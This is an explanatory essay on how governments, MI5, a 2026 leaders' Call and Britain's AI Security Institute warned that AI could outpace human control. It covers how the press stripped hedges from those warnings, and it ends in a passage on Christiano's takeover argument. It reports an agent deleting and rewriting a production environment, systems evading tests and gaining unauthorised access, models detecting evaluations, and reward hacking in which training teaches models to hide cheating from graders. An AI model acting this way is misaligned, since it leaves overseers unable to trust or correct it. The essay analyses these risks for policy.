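# Official warnings that AI could become uncontrollable, and what a sudden transition would involve

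## What "uncontrollable AI" and "a sudden transition" mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks for which people normally need intelligence, such as writing, programming or spotting a tumour on a scan. In 2025 and 2026, heads of government, security services and United Nations bodies began to warn that AI could advance faster than people can oversee it. The fear dates back to at least 1951, when the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas on the subject; Muehlhauser, 2012).

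Turing did not explain in his remark what "taking control" would involve, and "uncontrollable" is no clearer today. It has at least three meanings, which call for different remedies.

### Escape, lag and irreversibility

An AI system can escape its operators' control for a time, doing things they do not want and cannot stop. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes a mild case from December 2025. An AI system called Kiro deleted and rewrote the software environment of AWS Cost Explorer, a part of Amazon's cloud service, and an outage of more than 13 hours followed. Somebody had given Kiro the authority to do this, apparently by accident, so it did not break through any restrictions. Still, the operators did not have the system they wanted during the outage.

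A technology can also outpace its regulators while every copy of it does exactly what its user asks. For example, a litigant can now use AI to produce a fake recording or document for almost nothing, while the court has to spend time and money to find out whether it is genuine. Courts struggle with this because they built their procedures when forgery took some work.

Finally, some processes are impossible to stop or reverse once they have begun. Chin and colleagues mention an AI system that runs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain and no single party owns. Even if the system does exactly what its author intended and regulators fully understand it, nobody can switch it off.

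Tighter engineering helps against escape but does little for an overloaded court, which needs faster rule-making. An irreversible process has to be decided on before it starts, so arguments about acting early rely heavily on this last meaning. The most serious scenarios combine all three meanings of "uncontrollable".

### What researchers mean by loss of control

The nearest thing to an agreed definition comes from the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, with an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. By the definition in the latest edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), control is lost when at least one general-purpose AI system is running outside anyone's control and people could get it back only at extreme cost, or not at all. "General-purpose" means the systems can do many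 kinds of task.

Because the definition says "anyone's" control, it excludes a stolen system that obeys the thief. The condition about regaining control excludes any fault that an operator can end by pulling a plug. The glossary of the same document uses a slightly different test, that there is no clear path to regaining control. If a government knew how to stop a system by shutting down every data centre in the country, but doing so would be ruinously expensive, that would be loss of control under the main definition but arguably not under the glossary's.

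Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for such a scenario:

- **Capability.** The system must be able to undermine human control. Experts do not agree on the exact mix of abilities, but it would include hiding behaviour from monitors, carrying out long plans without help, and resisting attempts to shut it down.
- **Propensity.** The system must tend to use those abilities in ways that lead to a loss of control. Somebody might instruct it to. The more common worry is misalignment, a tendency to behave in ways that conflict with what developers, users or society intend.
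- **Deployment.** People must put the system somewhere that gives it the access and opportunity to do harm. What matters is how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do.

Propensity need not involve malice. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues recount, researchers trained an AI to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the AI ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only while the coin stayed in place. The mismatch was harmless in this case, but the concern is that the same sort of mismatch could arise in a system that runs part of a power grid.

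The scenario needs all three conditions, so removing any one of them would prevent it, but some are harder to remove than others. Capability and propensity are hard even to measure, partly because models now regularly detect when they are being tested. Deployment is a human decision, so Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, concentrate their advice there. They recommend giving a system only the permissions its task requires and thinking through beforehand what each tool would let it do. This approach is vulnerable to competition, because a firm that withholds permissions gets less work out of its AI than a rival that grants them.

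Stix and colleagues compared definitions of loss of control from governments, researchers and other safety-critical industries, and found disagreement on whether the AI must exceed human intelligence and whether the loss must be permanent. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for instance, does not imply that the loss is permanent. Stix and colleagues propose grading events by severity (how many people they affect, and how badly) and persistence (how hard they are to interrupt). "Deviation" covers some harm that people can contain fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control means great damage that people can contain with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control means maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction.

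The Kiro outage would probably count as a deviation. The safety report's definition seems to run from somewhere in the upper part of the bounded range to extinction. A politician who warns of "loss of control" may mean any part of that span.

### Losing control when no machine gains it

All these definitions are about whether people can restrain an AI. Chin and colleagues focus instead on the people, defining control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. They point out that a farmer who cannot cook will go hungry even after an excellent harvest. By this definition, humans can lose control through disruption alone, even if no AI gains it.

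In their account, any institution can absorb only a limited amount of disturbance. If AI multiplies the fake exhibits submitted to a court, for example, the court may no longer be able to settle what happened. It would then have lost control over that goal without anyone else gaining it. AI can also reduce an institution's capacity to absorb disturbance. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors became about 6% worse at finding tumours unaided after several months of working with AI.

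The drawback of the definition is its breadth. By Chin and colleagues' own account, losses of this kind have existed for a long time, and a lorry driver's brief skid on a wet road qualifies. They handle this by asking, in each case, who has lost control and at what level. A driver who skids and recovers loses control of the wheels for a second but can still make the delivery, while a fatal skid ends every goal the driver had. This approach is sensible, but it means that a listener learns very little from "we have lost control" without also knowing who has lost it and at what level.

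The narrower definition is more useful for judging official warnings because it distinguishes a catastrophe from a temporary setback. The wider argument is still a reply to the common reassurance that an AI too weak to take over is also too weak to seriously damage people's ability to run their own affairs.

A slower route lies between the two. People may hand over so many decisions to AI that they gradually lose control as institutions come to depend on it, with no single moment of escape. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control and distinguish it from the active kind. It is also called "gradual loss of control."

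### Frontier models, agents and the intelligence explosion

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary today.

An agent, such as Kiro, is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and uses tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent can run a destructive command itself, whereas a chatbot can only write one out for a person to run. This is the main reason agents come up so often in discussions of control.

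Developers can assign AI research to agents. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build more capable AI systems, with less human involvement each round. In an early account of this process, the British statistician I. J. Good (1962) imagined starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then working up at greater expense to that of a baby, and then of "the baby Newton". The final step was to teach the machine its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He thought an explosive development in science would follow.

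The version people still cite is in his 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

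The reasoning shows that another round of improvement is possible, but not how long it would take, and whether there is an "explosion" depends entirely on that. Suppose the first machine needs 12 months to design its successor. If every later round takes half as long as the one before, the rounds take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and the whole endless series fits within two years. A physical limit, such as a shortage of chips, would interrupt the series well before its end, but "intelligence explosion" describes this pattern, in which each advance arrives sooner than the last. If every round takes 12 months, progress is steady and there is no explosion. If the easy improvements come first, so that the rounds take 12, 18 and 27 months, progress slows even though AI is still improving itself. Good's premises are compatible with all three patterns.

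Good was also wrong about the timing, since he thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. The missed date doesn't refute the mechanism, but it is a fair reason to be cautious about the dates in newer forecasts.

### Two speeds

A sudden transition is a change in what AI can do, and in its effects on society, that happens faster than law, training and institutions normally adapt. AI's capabilities and its social effects may change at different speeds.

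Capability can jump on the day a developer finishes a new model. Most social effects come later, through diffusion, the spread of a technology into ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues say that organisational friction, the work of fitting new systems to old ones, and cost all slow diffusion. By their figures, some 30% of American workers used general-purpose AI in December 2024, and 46% did about half a year later. Use was uneven across American industries, with reported rates ranging from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture. Despite the fairly fast overall uptake, national studies in Denmark and the United States had so far found no discernible link between AI and overall employment.

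Software can also have a sudden effect on society without a sudden leap in what it can do. In the "flash crash" of 2010, which Chin and colleagues use as an example, standard trading algorithms with no AI in them fell into a rapid feedback loop and briefly crashed the stock market. The effect was sudden because institutions had already made the software part of an important system.

Slow diffusion of AI is reassuring about mass unemployment, which would require millions of employers to change how they work. It offers little reassurance about an agent escaping its operators, because that requires only the one deployment the agent is already in.

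### Weighing a rare harm that nobody can undo

Experts disagree about whether severe loss of control is plausible and how likely it is. Some think it could lead to human extinction. Others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Governments still have to decide how much effort the possibility deserves, and the usual starting point is expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size.

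Suppose two risks each have an expected loss of $1 billion a year. The first is a software fault that happens 1,000 times a year and costs $1 million each time. The second is a catastrophe that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year and would cost $1 trillion. Judged by expected loss alone, the two deserve equal spending, but hardly any government would treat them alike.

One reason is that officials will get much more evidence about the software fault than about the catastrophe. After a single year they will know the fault's rate to within a few per cent. They will probably learn nothing about the catastrophe, since there is a 99% chance that it will not happen in the first ten years. If its true probability were ten times higher, at 1 in 100 a year, the chance of ten years without it would still be about 90%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore barely help officials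 distinguish an expected loss of $1 billion a year from one of $10 billion.

The other reason is that recovery may be impossible. Insurers can pool the risk of many small faults, and engineers can try a fix, see what happens and try another. But if a catastrophe is irreversible, any safeguard has to be in place before it first happens. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance each year adds up to a nearly 1 in 10 chance of at least one catastrophe in a century.

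Expected loss also has limits, which economists explored in a long argument over climate change. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, studied harms with "fat tails", meaning the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly as they get worse. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance of losing $10 billion, 1 in 100 of losing $100 billion, 1 in 1,000 of losing $1 trillion, and so on without end. Each step adds another $1 billion to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit. The economist William Nordhaus notes that, in the extreme case, fat tails combined with unlimited exposure make the expected loss infinite, and standard analysis can break down.

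Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe* asks how much people should pay to avoid a tiny risk of total destruction. An infinite expected loss can't be used to set that budget, because it would justify spending any amount. The same multiplication would also justify opposite policies. Someone who thinks advanced AI might prevent a different catastrophe, such as a pandemic, can use it to argue for building AI faster.

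A more modest argument still holds, which is that some mistakes are easier to correct than others. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench rules that do not work, while those that wait for proof may leave society exposed to serious harm. If officials wrongly limit what agents may do in a power grid, they lose some benefits but can lift the limit next year. If they wrongly decide against a limit, and control is lost in the full sense of the definition, they may never be able to correct the mistake. This favours early precautions that have small downsides and are easy to withdraw, but gives much less support to those that have large downsides and would be hard to undo.

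## What official warnings say, and how their wording changes in public

How much precaution an official warning can justify depends on the kind of loss it describes and how sure its author is. People who repeat the warning tend to leave out both details. This happened to a letter that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests AI models, sent to the prime minister in November 2026. It had happened to earlier warnings too, but to a lesser degree.

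### From Bletchley to MI5

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. The United States and China were among them, according to BusinessLIVE's *US, China and scores of governments sign AI safety ‘Bletchley Declaration’* (2023). The declaration, as quoted in a House of Lords Library briefing, warned of substantial risks that "may arise" from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The reason it gave was that nobody fully understood what frontier models could do, so their abilities were hard to predict. It proposed modest remedies, mainly research, better testing and more openness from developers.

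A day later the host, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, described the same discussions in stronger terms. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) told delegates that they had looked at everything from bias to the risk of "even losing control of AI completely". He didn't claim that this was likely, but his wording excludes minor failures that "issues of control" could cover, such as a chatbot ignoring an instruction.

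MI5, Britain's domestic security service, took up the subject two years later. In his annual public speech on threats to the country, in October 2025, its director general, Sir Ken McCallum, said that MI5 also needed to "scope out" the "potential future risks" from autonomous AI systems "which may evade human oversight and control". He qualified the warning, saying that he would choose his words carefully because of the danger of hype, that he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios, and that he was on the whole an optimist about technology. He said AI might never "mean" people harm, but it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause it. He asked only that MI5, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the AI Security Institute think now about what defending the country might require in future.

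Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, based a parliamentary question on this passage, for a short debate scheduled for 8 January 2026. He asked what ministers were doing to keep advanced AI safe and controllable, given MI5's "warning". He quoted McCallum accurately, keeping "potential" and "may", but left out the disclaimers. Westminster Brief records a Lords exchange in which a peer said that superintelligent AI (AI that would outdo people at every intellectual task) "undoubtedly does present risks" and cited the same line from McCallum in support. McCallum's passage is about autonomous systems and does not mention superintelligence.

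The quotations were accurate, but the repeated sentence contained only part of McCallum's doubt. He expressed the rest in the sentences around it, which readers didn't see unless someone quoted the whole passage, as the House of Lords Library did. The Library added that experts at that time agreed that AI systems could not undermine human control, but disagreed about when, if ever, active loss of control would become a significant risk.

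### A statement that 22 leaders could sign

In the summer of 2026, the warnings spread beyond Britain. Chinese Premier Li Qiang issued one in June, the United Nations' scientific panel on AI did so in its preliminary report in July, and European Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen did so in August. Twenty-two leaders signed a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), on the Finnish President's website on 21 September.

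The Call is short and carefully worded. It opens with AI's potential to improve lives, then gives its evidence: capable systems have recently got round testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained access to real-world systems without permission. The closest it comes to a forecast is the leaders' report that "leading scientists and executives" are warning that development "could outpace our ability to manage emerging risks". A government can sign that sentence without taking a view on whether the scientists and executives are right, which may be part of the reason so many did.

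Where the leaders speak for themselves, they state a principle. AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", they write, and nobody has to estimate a probability to agree with that. They go on to ask for three things:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
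- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

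The Call's wording is looser than it looks. The leaders demand "mandatory" testing from companies, but only a government can force an unwilling company to test. The phrase "explore creating" does not commit anyone to create anything. This looseness helped the Call attract signatories from 20 countries at launch, including Germany, Canada, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and Kazakhstan, plus the European Commission. The United States, China and Britain had all agreed to the Bletchley Declaration but were absent from the Call at launch, though it stayed open for other leaders to endorse. The absence of the United States and China matters most, because their companies build most of the models in question.

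A week later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a response by its policy director. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) went further than the Call by asking for immediate limits on the use of recursive self-improvement. The Call does not mention recursive self-improvement, which was central to the British warning two months later.

### The Institute's letter

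The AI Security Institute began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in 2025. Until recently, the Institute presented itself in public much like a laboratory. In December 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presented two years of the Institute's test results and stressed that they were not intended as policy recommendations. Some results were encouraging. The Institute's testers needed only minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, in one generation of models, but several hours in a later one. Every system tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass.

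Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, directors of the AI Security Institute, addressed a four-page letter dated 29 November 2026 to Prime Minister Andy Burnham. The government published it the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Its main sentences reached the public through Burnham, who read from it to MPs, and through a Reuters report published in The Straits Times as *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, published a longer paraphrase.

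In that paraphrase, the argument starts from what AI companies have told the Institute about their own research. In August 2026 Claude, the AI model made by the American company Anthropic, did most of the work in 26% of the company's research tasks, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, the average researcher was directing AI agents whose daily output equalled almost six eight-hour working days, up from about half a day at the start of the year. Neither company had handed the whole research process over to AI, and Anthropic had not yet recorded any fully autonomous development of a new model.

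De Zoete and Burnikell thought that further automation could lead to recursive self-improvement, with changes that used to take years arriving much sooner. Their mechanism does not require AI to take over all of the research. If AI writes more code and runs more experiments than the staff can check, the company has to give some of the checking to other AI systems. Any mistake those systems miss can affect the next generation of models, which will write still more code and do more of the checking. People are still involved at every stage but understand a shrinking share of what they approve.

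Outsiders would understand even less. The directors pointed out that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. Developers also set their own limits on acceptable risk, and outsiders often can't verify that they stay within those limits. In September, LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model even from the Institute, although the Cabinet Office replied that the two were still working closely together. According to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which summarises a Politico article, the directors added that signs of recursive self-improvement may appear only once the process is under way.

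Their central conclusion, which they introduced with "we believe, though remain highly uncertain", was that unless something changes, AI systems "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They were uncertain partly because they did not know when AI development would speed up, or by how much, although they thought it could happen as early as 2027. Shortages of computing power and new training data might slow progress, and so might the fact that current models cannot make sense of ambiguous results. Much of the evidence also came from the companies' assessments of themselves.

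The conclusion is only about what could happen, and the directors were highly uncertain even about that. Taken literally, this is slightly odd, because it takes little evidence to be confident that something *could* happen. They presumably meant that the prospect is serious and that the evidence is too thin to estimate how likely it is.

Intelligence analysts learned long ago that people interpret such phrases very differently. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had in mind odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but he later recalled that a State Department official had taken the phrase to mean something much less likely. When Kent asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. British intelligence analysts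 now use a published scale that ties words such as "unlikely" to percentage ranges. "Highly uncertain" is not on the scale and would not really fit there, because it describes the quality of the evidence without indicating the odds.

The next table compares the letter with the earlier warnings. As before, "escape" means a system that its operators cannot stop, and "lag" means a technology that outpaces its overseers.

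| Warning | Who would lose control of what | How | How soon | Stated confidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Developers, of frontier models (escape, by implication) | Poorly understood models depart from what people intend | No date | Risks "may arise" | Research, testing tools, openness from developers |
| MI5 director general, October 2025 | Overseers, of autonomous systems (escape) | Systems evade oversight, with or without harmful intent | "In the years ahead" | "Potential" risks that "may" occur; not a forecast | Security agencies think about defence now |
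| A Call for Control, September 2026 | Industry and governments, of the risks from frontier models (lag, with incidents of escape as evidence) | Development outpaces the management of risk | No date, but governments "must act now" | "Could", on the word of scientists and executives | Testing, independent evaluation, shared standards, perhaps an international institution |
| The Institute's letter, November 2026 | Developers and governments, of AI research (lag, which could lead to escape) | AI does more research than people can check | Faster progress possible in 2027 | "Could", and "highly uncertain" | Voluntary industry standards on monitoring, transparency and risk management |

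McCallum worried about a system escaping human control, while the 2026 warnings are mainly about people falling behind. The second fear is less dramatic but in some ways harder to dismiss, because it does not require an AI that resists its operators. None of the four focuses on irreversibility, though the Institute comes closest when it says the signs may arrive after the process has begun. None includes a probability or a call to stop developing AI.

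### What became of "highly uncertain"

On 30 November, Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of the House of Commons select committees. Reuters quotes him reading out the Institute's conclusion in full, including the caveat "though remain highly uncertain". He also said that the picture was not "all doom" and that he did not wish to be alarmist.

He went further in his own words, saying that AI had reached a tipping point and could turn into "a technology that creates significant harm" (Associated Press, 2026). In September, when an opposition leader pressed him about AI, he had said only that it posed risks to national security and might also help keep the country safer.

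10 Downing Street then issued a press release, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which does not include the phrase "highly uncertain". The release is still somewhat cautious when it says it "looks like we could be approaching" a moment when AI development involves little or no human input. But it also quotes Burnham as saying, without qualification, that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". A reporter who read only the release would not have known that the Institute doubted its own conclusion.

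Many reporters did know, but they still changed the hedge. The Associated Press wrote that the Institute believes this "though is not certain", which turned deep doubt into the ordinary doubt that accompanies most predictions. A doctor who is 95% sure of a diagnosis is "not certain", but nobody would call her "highly uncertain". The agency's headline, as carried by WSOC-TV, expressed no doubt: *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

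International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* kept the words "highly uncertain" but applied them only to the pace of progress. In a separate sentence, it reported that the Institute "warned" that capabilities could outrun control. The directors were unsure about the pace, but in the sentence that Burnham read out, the doubt covers the conclusion itself. A reader of this version would think that only the timing was in question.

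Other outlets dropped the hedge and made the claim stronger. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* added the word "soon" and turned a warning about oversight lagging behind capabilities into one about AI escaping control. Polish Express, a Polish-language outlet in Britain, went further. Its *Burnham apeluje o globalne działania dotyczące AI. Sytuacja jest alarmująca* reported that, according to forecasts by the prime minister's own advisers, the technology is close to slipping out of human control. The second half of that headline means "the situation is alarming", a view the article attributes to Burnham.

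The largest change appears in Head Topics' *PM Andy Burnham Lacks AI Urgency Amid Warnings of Recursive Self-Improvement Risks*, a condensed version of a Daily Mail article. It says the Institute's directors warned that systems "have advanced beyond meaningful human control", but they had warned only that this could happen, and were highly uncertain about it. Either the newspaper or the summariser may have introduced the error.

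These few reports do not show how common each change was. Of these, Inc. Russia gave the fullest list of the directors' doubts, including the shortage of computing power, the self-reported figures and the directors' admission that they might be wrong. Reuters also included the full hedge, though deep in the article. The short summary at the top of The Straits Times' page, labelled "AI generated", left it out.

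As with McCallum's speech, grammar strongly affected which qualifiers the reports kept. Most kept "could", which is part of the verb. "Though remain highly uncertain" is set off by commas, so an editor can delete it and still have a complete sentence.

The government's doubt about a cyberattack also faded, as the Institute's had. The attack had just forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and Burnham discussed it in the same session. 10 Downing Street wrote that the attack's speed and nature "suggested" the use of AI tools and that investigations were continuing, but ITPro called it "a major AI-fuelled attack". Even if that is right, the attack is poor evidence for the letter's conclusion because, as far as anyone has said, the AI did what the attackers wanted. The usual definition of loss of control excludes such misuse, but a reader who meets both stories in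 one article will easily take the attack as proof of the warning.

### Four functions of a frame

Two academic theories help explain why these changes matter. Robert Entman, an American scholar of political communication, argued in 1993 that to frame something is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable. People can use a frame to define a problem, identify its cause, make a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. His example was American news coverage during the Cold War, which presented a civil war abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, "atheistic aggression" as the judgement, and American support for the other side as the remedy. Accepting that account of the cause made it much easier to accept the remedy.

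Wording alone can change decisions. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between a safe and a risky programme against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the safe programme was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it, but only 22% did when it was described as one under which 400 people would die.

The Institute's letter covers all four of Entman's functions, some more fully than others. The problem it describes is that capability may outgrow oversight. The cause it gives is AI companies' practice of using AI to build their next models, in private and faster than staff can check. Its judgement is mostly implicit. The directors observe that developers set their own limits on risk and that outsiders often cannot verify them, hinting that a dangerous industry should not be run this way. The remedy is a set of draft standards that companies would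 adopt voluntarily.

Burnham describes the same problem as the letter but changes almost everything else. In the press release he says that "AI advances towards systems that could build themselves". This wording leaves out the companies, so AI seems to be advancing by itself. He says explicitly that elected governments, serving the public, must shape the technology, and that humans must always retain control. He proposes an international agreement, which he calls the "Manchester Compact" and hopes to conclude at the summit of the G20 group of large economies in November 2027. It would rest on four "guardrails": people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks, independent experts can check them, and the public benefits.

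The change of cause matters because someone could ask companies to automate less of their research if they are choosing to do it, as Brakel proposed in September, whereas governments can only prepare for AI's arrival if it is simply advancing. Burnham telephoned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, pressed them on the pace of progress and asked developers to be transparent. But by his account the companies' main duty is to tell people what they are doing, and the letter's description of the cause would justify a more intrusive demand.

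### When an issue becomes a matter of security

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the other theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They argue that people turn a subject into a security issue by talking about it in a particular way. Somebody with authority declares that a threat endangers the survival of something valuable, such as a state or a way of life, and on that basis claims the right to take emergency measures outside the normal rules. The declaration alone is only a "securitising move", which succeeds if the audience accepts it.

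Such a move usually presents a threat to survival, a point of no return and a way out. It is more likely to succeed when the speaker holds an official position. The theory is designed to apply whether or not the threat is real. Smallpox and an imaginary conspiracy can both be securitised, so calling AI "securitised" does not mean that anyone has made the danger up.

Britain had been moving in this direction before the letter. When the government renamed the AI Safety Institute, it said the new name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". A ministerial statement to Parliament described the country as "alive to the security risks of today" and added that future risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The head of MI5 then raised the subject, which gave it a kind of authority that computer scientists could not.

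Burnham's evidence contains most of the plot. Human control is under threat, the "tipping point" is the point of no return, and the Manchester Compact is the way out. "Draw a line in the sand" is the language of military ultimatums. But his evidence lacks the last step, an emergency measure such as seizing a data centre or ordering a halt to training. Burnham announced a cabinet committee, a review of the government's cyber defences and a diplomatic programme for the coming year, all of which are normal politics. He may ask for more later, since he said that the world couldn't wait for the leaders' summit to act.

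The letter fits the pattern even less. It describes a serious threat and possibly a point of no return, since the signs may come too late. But the solution it proposes is a voluntary code, which nobody would propose in order to suspend the normal rules. On this theory, the directors were bringing a technical subject into ordinary politics, and Burnham began to turn it into an emergency but did not finish doing so.

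A compact needs the agreement of the G20, but the president of the group's largest economy publicly dismisses such guardrails.

Buzan and his co-authors thought it was usually better to keep a subject within ordinary politics, because emergencies cut debate short and concentrate power. Security status does attract money quickly, and Burnham's government had just committed another £500 million to testing frontier AI and to defences against cyberattacks. But security agencies tend to keep evidence secret, so a government that accepted the warning as purely a security matter might learn more while telling the public less. One of the letter's main complaints is that outsiders already see too little of the evidence.

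### What a short warning can keep

Not everyone needed to repeat the letter word for word. A prime minister has to persuade people who will never read four pages from a research institute. A head of government can endorse the sentence "Humans must always retain control over AI systems", and a voter can remember it. Officials can also test later proposals against it.

Hedges can also mislead, because some readers take "highly uncertain" to mean "unlikely", which is not what the directors wrote. Uncertainty about a serious danger is a reason for caution. The signs of recursive self-improvement may appear only after it has begun, so a government that waits for the uncertainty to clear may act too late. A politician who keeps the hedge therefore has to explain it, but headlines are too short to include the explanation.

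The loss is still real, and it is greatest when people choose a remedy. The letter's proposals suit a government that doesn't know what is happening, because monitoring, transparency and outside checks are mostly ways of finding out. They would be useful whether the danger turned out to be large or small. But a voluntary transparency standard would be absurd against AI that has already "advanced beyond meaningful human control". Readers who believe the exaggerated version have good reason to think the proposed response is too weak, and they may turn to drastic measures that the evidence doesn't support. If they later learn that the warning was exaggerated, they may dismiss the original too.

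The word "soon" can also weaken public trust in the warning. If, for illustration, the kind of acceleration the directors describe has a 10% chance of happening each year, the chance of three years passing without it is about 73%. Three such years would be consistent with the letter, which says that the timing is unknown. But people who had heard "soon" would reasonably feel that the forecast had failed, and would be harder to persuade in the fourth year, even though the risk would be no lower than before.

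Some ways of shortening a warning lose much less of its meaning than others. Reuters also quoted the letter as saying that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence" that they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. This sentence describes the current evidence and makes no prediction, so the hedge about the future doesn't apply to it. A developer could refute it now by producing the evidence.

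News outlets also reported this point more accurately than the forecast. The summary on The Straits Times' page dropped the forecast's hedge but kept this point intact. UA.News reported it accurately at third hand. Polish Express had told its readers that AI was close to slipping out of human control, but it translated this point almost word for word.

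## The case that control could be lost within a few years

Unlike the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute, Paul Christiano has given several estimates of the odds. He helped invent the training method that made chatbots such as ChatGPT practical, led safety work at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026, and joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation in September. In November 2026, speaking for himself, he gave the Hinton Lectures, an annual series on AI safety in Toronto. He began by saying that "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years," which he called his most important sentence.

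He defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and making the decisions on Earth that people make now. Anyone who tried to stop them, including a president, would have about as much chance as one person against the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon after, but his definition doesn't require any deaths. A takeover is narrower than loss of control, which requires only that nobody is in charge.

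His argument has four premises:

1. Companies are automating AI research, so AI could start to improve much faster within a year or two.
2. Training rewards high scores, and penalising cheating can teach a model to hide it better.
3. Very many agents, faster and more capable than people, would soon be at work.
4. Stopping late in this process is harder than stopping early.

Faster research and huge numbers of agents would make AI able to overpower people. The point about training explains why it might try.

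### Faster research

Christiano's main example is mathematics, where he argues that AI brought about more progress in October 2026 than the previous decade had. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he called this a warning shot and asked what would happen if machine learning, the field that produces AI, sped up in the same way. He conceded that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on scarce computing power. But it also gets far more money and attention, because automating it is a major goal of AI companies.

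In a statement on joining OpenAI's board, one member said he thinks that if AI took over AI research completely, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's chatbots (Raj, 2026, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). He added that the evidence for such an acceleration is still uncertain.

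If the premise is true, every safety check gets slower relative to AI development. At ten times today's pace, AI would advance as much during a three-month review of a new model as it now does in 30 months, and the findings would describe a model that the company had long since replaced. Christiano also predicted that people would have to rely on AI to check AI, in an interview before the lectures, BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. The Institute's directors later made the same prediction.

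Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI but writes for himself, argues that this fear is oversimplified. It agrees that letting AI control the development of its successors, with little practical oversight, would be a bad idea. It objects, though, that people now treat any use of AI to improve AI as the same thing, although researchers have long used AI this way. The distinction is fair, but Christiano's prediction suggests that a company could drift from using AI in its research to letting AI control that research without ever deciding to.

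### Why training could produce a conflict

Christiano admits it is strange for people to end up in conflict with programs they wrote to do what they wanted. His explanation starts with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The grader can score only what is visible to it, so if a model finds a way to pass a programming test without writing a working program, training strengthens the trick just as it would a real solution.

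A company can penalise cheating during training, but only the cheating it detects. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds half the time and earns 1 point when it does, for an average of 0.5. A cheat earns 1 point if it goes undetected and loses 1 point if the grader catches it. If the grader catches crude cheating 80% of the time, crude cheating averages minus 0.6, and training steers the model away from it. If the grader catches careful cheating only 10% of the time, careful cheating averages 0.8, so training still rewards it more than honesty.

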